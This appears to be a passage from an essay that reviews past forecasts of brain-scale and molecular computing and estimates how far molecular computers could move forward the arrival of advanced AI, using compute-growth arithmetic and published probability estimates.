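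Bostrom's figure of 100 signals a second is too high, since neurons fire about once a second or less on average. With one signal a second, his calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. But a simulation might also need details that he left out. The Blue Brain project, which began in 2005, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail on a computer performing about 2.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. In a postscript, Bostrom scaled this up to 2 × 10¹⁹ for a whole brain, although his own figure of 10¹¹ neurons would make it ten times higher.

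In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. His main estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

Bostrom then estimated when computers would reach these speeds. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so it would take about 6 doublings to reach 10¹⁴ and 16 to reach 10¹⁷. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to have such machines of their own.

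He expected the silicon technology of the time to reach its physical limit in about 2007. But he thought extreme ultraviolet light, stacked layers and parallel processors could keep computers improving, and he mentioned molecular nanotechnology only as something to consider "in the longer term". Other forecasters relied much more on molecular nanotechnology.

### When did people expect molecular computers?

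In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler compared the speeds of electronic and nerve signals and concluded that a brain-like electronic device could think about a million times faster than a person. If each of its signals used as much energy as a nerve signal, the device would need 20 million watts.

By 1991, some forecasts included dates. John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, thought that existing electronics might be less than ten years from "hitting the wall", according to the Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*. He expected molecular devices to be a thousand times faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient. Patrick Arnett of IBM, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Paths Pioneers and Progress*, extrapolated the trend in miniaturisation to the scale of atoms around 2020. A 1993 prediction from *Wired*, in a collection kept by Elon University, had devices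 reaching molecular size around 2015 and a million supercomputers fitting in a pocket.

Ralph Merkle argued in MIT Technology Review in 1997 that computers could stay "on schedule" with the trend only if someone developed molecular manufacturing by about 2010 or 2020. He expected a computer the size of a sugar cube to carry out 10¹⁸ instructions a second. He added that the schedule could slip and that it depended on how hard people worked on the technology.

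The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) was more confident in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers built since 1900. That speed doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001, and growth had continued through four changes of technology. He therefore expected a sixth technology to take over when the fifth, integrated circuits, reached its limits. Kurzweil (2007) said the sixth would be three-dimensional molecular computing and called this "very much a mainstream view".

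Computing has moved to a new technology four times, which is some evidence that it will do so again, but this is little help in predicting which technology will come next or when it will be ready. Integrated circuits were already on sale when they replaced separate transistors in computers, but nobody had a molecular processor in 2001.

Some forecasts were more cautious. Semiconductor Digest's *Breakin' the law* (2002) reported that speakers at a conference put a self-assembling nanocomputer "perhaps decades ahead". In 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* judged that an assembler could plausibly take one to two decades, and noted that most estimates ranged from one to four decades. *Nanotechnology's Future*, in Scientific American, expected systems of molecular devices, possibly including extraordinarily small computers, to emerge after 2015 to 2020.

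| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing electronics may hit a wall within ten years (Walker) | about 1991 | Silicon chips are still improving |
| Miniaturisation reaches atoms around 2020 (Arnett) | about 1991 | Intel's gates are 14 nm long, about 60 silicon atoms |
| Molecular manufacturing needed by 2010 or 2020 (Merkle) | 1997 | Computing continued without it |
| Moore's law ends by 2019 and another technology takes over (Kurzweil) | 2001 | Growth slowed, but silicon kept its place |
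| Self-assembling nanocomputer perhaps decades away (Semiconductor Digest) | 2002 | Still possible |
| Assembler plausible in 10 to 20 years (*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*) | 2004 | A laboratory pattern of 18 carbon atoms in 2026 |
| Nanotube circuit on sale the next year (Kurzweil) | 2007 | Nanotube processors remain research devices |

James Tour, the chemist who had tried to make molecular memory, made the field's best-known missed prediction. More than twenty years ago he told *Wired* that commercial circuits made from single molecules were perhaps three to five years away. After Roswell's sensor chip appeared, he told Rice University (2021), "I was only off by an order of magnitude." That understates the error if the goal was a computer rather than a sensor.

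Predictions of silicon's end were no better. About every ten years, Gordon Moore predicted that Moore's law had about ten years left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Law of Continuing Returns*. In 2005 many researchers gave it another fifteen. Forecasters usually knew which physical problem would stop the current design, but had less idea how engineers might get around it.

### Brain-scale computers arrived without molecules

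Bostrom's hardware forecast held up very well. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and another IBM supercomputer passed 10¹⁷ on the standard test in 2018. He was also roughly right that silicon would need new methods by 2007. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s because chips were getting too hot, and chipmakers turned to new insulating materials, differently shaped transistors, and many processors working in parallel.

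Existing processors can also roughly match Merkle's 10¹⁸ instructions a second, though not in the volume of a sugar cube. About 67 Blackwell Ultra processors are together rated at 10¹⁸ four-bit operations a second and use up to 93 kilowatts. A four-bit operation is simpler than most instructions, so this comparison somewhat overstates the chips' performance.

Kurzweil's price prediction was less accurate. In 1999 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, by about 2020. Nvidia's RTX 5070, a graphics card that went on sale for $549 in 2025, is rated at about 10¹⁵ four-bit operations a second under favourable conditions. At that price, $1,000 buys about a tenth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, or 18 times Moravec's.

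Hardware alone did not produce advanced AI, however. Moravec's figure is the computing power needed to run a brain, and learning takes much more computation than running. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ in thirty years. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Blue Gene/L would have needed around 2,400 years to perform that many.

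Bostrom also expected the software to come from brain research, perhaps by 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. In 2012 a network trained by backpropagation on two gaming cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers still use the method for networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. He got the year right by luck. The important ideas needed far more computation than researchers had in 1997, but not a new kind of computer or a detailed understanding of the cortex.

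### How many years is a better computer worth?

Suppose that the computation used to train the largest models grows by a factor g each year. A new kind of computer then suddenly multiplies the available computation by F. Waiting t years on the old trend would have multiplied it by gᵗ, so the gain is worth the time at which gᵗ = F:

t = ln F / ln g.

Epoch AI has put recent growth at about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain equals about 2.9 years of growth (ln 100 / ln 5 = 4.61 / 1.61). The table also shows two slower trends. The slowest, 1.4-fold a year, is roughly what better and cheaper chips might provide if developers stopped increasing their spending.

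| Gain in computation | At fivefold growth | At twofold growth | At 1.4-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 3.3 years | 6.8 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 6.6 years | 14 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years | 20 years | 41 years |

Uncertainty about the brain's computing power affects the date as much as these gains do. Bostrom's two estimates of it differ by a factor of a thousand, so choosing between them shifts the date by 4.3 years if computation grows fivefold each year and by ten years if it doubles each year.

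F also depends on the silicon chips available at the time. A molecular computer that used 3,000 kT for a four-bit multiplication would be about 7,000 times more efficient than Blackwell Ultra, but only 17 times more efficient than Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best possible silicon. If energy were the only constraint, the advantage would equal 5.5 years of fivefold annual growth against Blackwell Ultra, and less than two years against the best possible silicon.

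### Can fivefold growth last?

Fivefold growth can't last much longer, because most of it comes from increased spending. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year for ten more years, a single run would cost about $630 billion in 2033.

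Electricity is another obstacle. The energy efficiency of chips had been doubling every 2.7 years, which means multiplying by about 1.29 each year. If training runs don't get longer, fivefold annual growth in computation then needs about 3.9 times as much power each year. If a run used 100 megawatts, one three years later would need nearly 6 gigawatts, and one five years later would need 87 gigawatts, close to a fifth of the average electricity consumption of the United States. Developers can reduce the power needed by using simpler arithmetic and longer runs, but not indefinitely.

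This is the best remaining argument that molecular hardware could matter. Once money and power stop growing quickly, a more efficient computer would bring advanced AI forward by many more years than it would now. If silicon stopped improving as well, g would approach 1 and the formula would give no finite answer. Progress would then depend on better software, and without a new kind of hardware, advanced AI might not arrive for a very long time.

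Better software weakens the argument, though. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, which is equivalent to nearly threefold growth in computation each year. Combined with hardware growth of only 1.4-fold a year, this gives about 3.9-fold, so a hundredfold gain equals 3.4 years of progress rather than 14. Software progress probably depends partly on how many experiments researchers can run, so it might slow down if hardware progress does, and a sudden supply of cheap computation might speed it up.

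### What the formula leaves out

A better processor doesn't make everything else in a data centre cheaper. If processors account for half the cost of computing, making them free would only double the computation that a given budget buys. That equals about five months of progress if computation grows fivefold a year. Getting the full hundredfold gain would also require cheaper memory, connections, cooling and buildings.

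Memory is already one of the main limits on AI hardware, although Bostrom expected the bottleneck to be processor speed. Large models use much of their time and energy moving stored numbers to the processor, so manufacturers place stacks of fast memory beside it and join them with very dense wiring. In 2023 a shortage of capacity for this packaging step limited the supply of Nvidia's AI chips, and by late 2025 demand from AI companies had sharply raised memory prices.

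A dense molecular memory might therefore help AI more than a molecular processor would, and it would also be easier to cool. But it would have to deliver data quickly as well as store it.

Training data could run short too. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that, as computation grows, the best results usually come from increasing the size of a model and the amount of training text in roughly equal proportion. A hundredfold increase in computation then calls for ten times as much text, and a millionfold increase for a thousand times as much. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand times that would be around fifty times Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text written by people. Models can also learn from generated text, or by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the shortage doesn't rule out progress,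 but a million times more computation might not be worth the full 8.6 years.

Even a billion-watt molecular computer would be too slow to replace ideas and data by evolving intelligence from scratch, as nature did. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. At 100 kT per operation, the computer would perform 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations a second, so it would need more than a million years to do as many. It would actually need even longer, because Cotra counted arithmetic operations, each of which takes many switch operations. A cleverer search could skip most of evolution's work, but designing one would again take ideas.

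Even after someone built a working prototype, it would take time to produce molecular computers in large numbers. Chipmakers began using extreme ultraviolet lithography in volume around 2019, about 33 years after Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images made with it in 1986. In a 2002 email exchange about the end of Moore's law, Hal Finney doubted that companies could move any of the new technologies from the laboratory to production within ten years, given the size of the chip industry. Eugen Leitl (2002) replied that self-assembled circuits don't use the processes of a chip factory and could be laid over existing silicon. That might make the molecular layer quick to produce once someone had a reliable recipe, but the silicon underneath would still come from a factory.

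### It depends on when AI would come anyway

Let A be the year when advanced AI would arrive without molecular computers, M the year when enough molecular computers are available, and t the value of the gain in years. If computation is the only thing holding AI back, the new arrival date is

the later of M and A − t,

provided that M comes before A. Otherwise nothing changes. The table assumes that M is 2045, which is an illustration and probably an optimistic one.

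| Advanced AI without molecular computers | With a gain worth 3 years | With a gain worth 14 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2050 | 2047 | 2045 |
| 2070 | 2067 | 2056 |

Forecasts of advanced AI range from the next few years to the second half of the century. If it comes by the early 2030s, molecular computers will almost certainly be too late to affect the date, because nobody has yet assembled even a small processor from molecules. They could be ready in time to affect a date around 2050. Computing power would probably be growing more slowly in that case, so any gain from molecular computers would make more difference.

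There are few careful estimates of M. In 2022 Ben Snodin, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, guessed that there was a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 and before transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. By advanced nanotechnology he meant machinery that can very quickly assemble small molecules into a wide range of cheap, high-performance products. He gave a 20–70% chance that such machinery is possible at all. If it is, his median date for its arrival was about 2110.

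Snodin called these numbers very rough and unstable. His main reason for pessimism was that in 35 years the field had made perhaps a tenth of the necessary progress, with few products to sell along the way. Walker had also raised the lack of early payoffs as a problem in 1991, but he thought demand for better computers would solve it. Snodin also expected more powerful computers to be among the technology's first major effects.

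His estimate gives a rough idea of how much the expected date could change. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive some years after 2040, a 1% chance of a gain worth 2.9 years brings the expected date forward by about ten days, and a 2% chance of one worth 8.6 years brings it forward by about two months. A useful self-assembled computer could be much less capable than Snodin's advanced nanotechnology, so it might well arrive sooner, but it would probably also bring a smaller gain.

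The average doesn't reflect the risk of a sudden jump. With steady growth, a hundredfold gain takes three years, and people see gradually stronger AI systems along the way. If the same gain arrived all at once, developers could skip those systems, and everyone else would have less time to find out what the new ones could do. The gain would be spread out if construction were slow, but not if factories could copy themselves within hours, as Drexler's supporters envisage.

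### Could AI bring molecular computers sooner?

AI is now more likely to speed up the development of molecular computers than the reverse. It already helps with Ulmer's old problem of not knowing which proteins to make. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold.

Protein design has improved since then. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes, designed from scratch with AI's help, that break a common kind of chemical bond. Ulmer would have needed custom enzymes to make and join his circuit's parts. The same year, researchers in Switzerland and elsewhere published BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to bind chosen targets. On average, almost half of the designs they tested worked, though the rate varied from 10% to 100% depending on the target. Older methods often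 required testing thousands of candidates.

The closest thing yet to Ulmer's genome came in September 2025. Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model trained on natural genomes to write whole genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria. They tested around 300, and 16 produced working viruses. In each of those 16 cases, the bacterium made the virus's parts from the artificial genome, and the parts then assembled themselves.

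A circuit would be much harder to design than a virus. The model could learn from many related viruses, and King and colleagues based their designs on one whose genome has only about 5,400 bases. Electronic circuits have no natural genomes for a model to learn from, and they need wires and electrical contacts. AI can suggest better molecules and contacts, but someone has to make and measure them before there is enough data to learn from.

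Laboratory work therefore limits how much AI can help. For example, if a molecular computer took thirty years to develop and half of that was design, an AI that did the design instantly would still leave fifteen years of experiments and factory building. Automated laboratories could shorten that time, and it could be much shorter if simulations became accurate enough to replace many of the experiments.

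Snodin estimated this route separately. He multiplied a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040 by a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible and a 40% chance that AI would then deliver it in time, which gives about 3%. That is more than the 1–2% chance he gave nanotechnology of arriving without such AI. Raising the chance of transformative AI by 2040 to 50% and keeping his other numbers would give 10%.

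In that case molecular computers would come too late to affect when advanced AI arrives, but they could still affect what it does afterwards. Bostrom pointed out that an AI with human abilities would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast, without any improvement to its software. A hundredfold gain could let the same data centres run a hundred times as many copies, as long as memory and power kept up.
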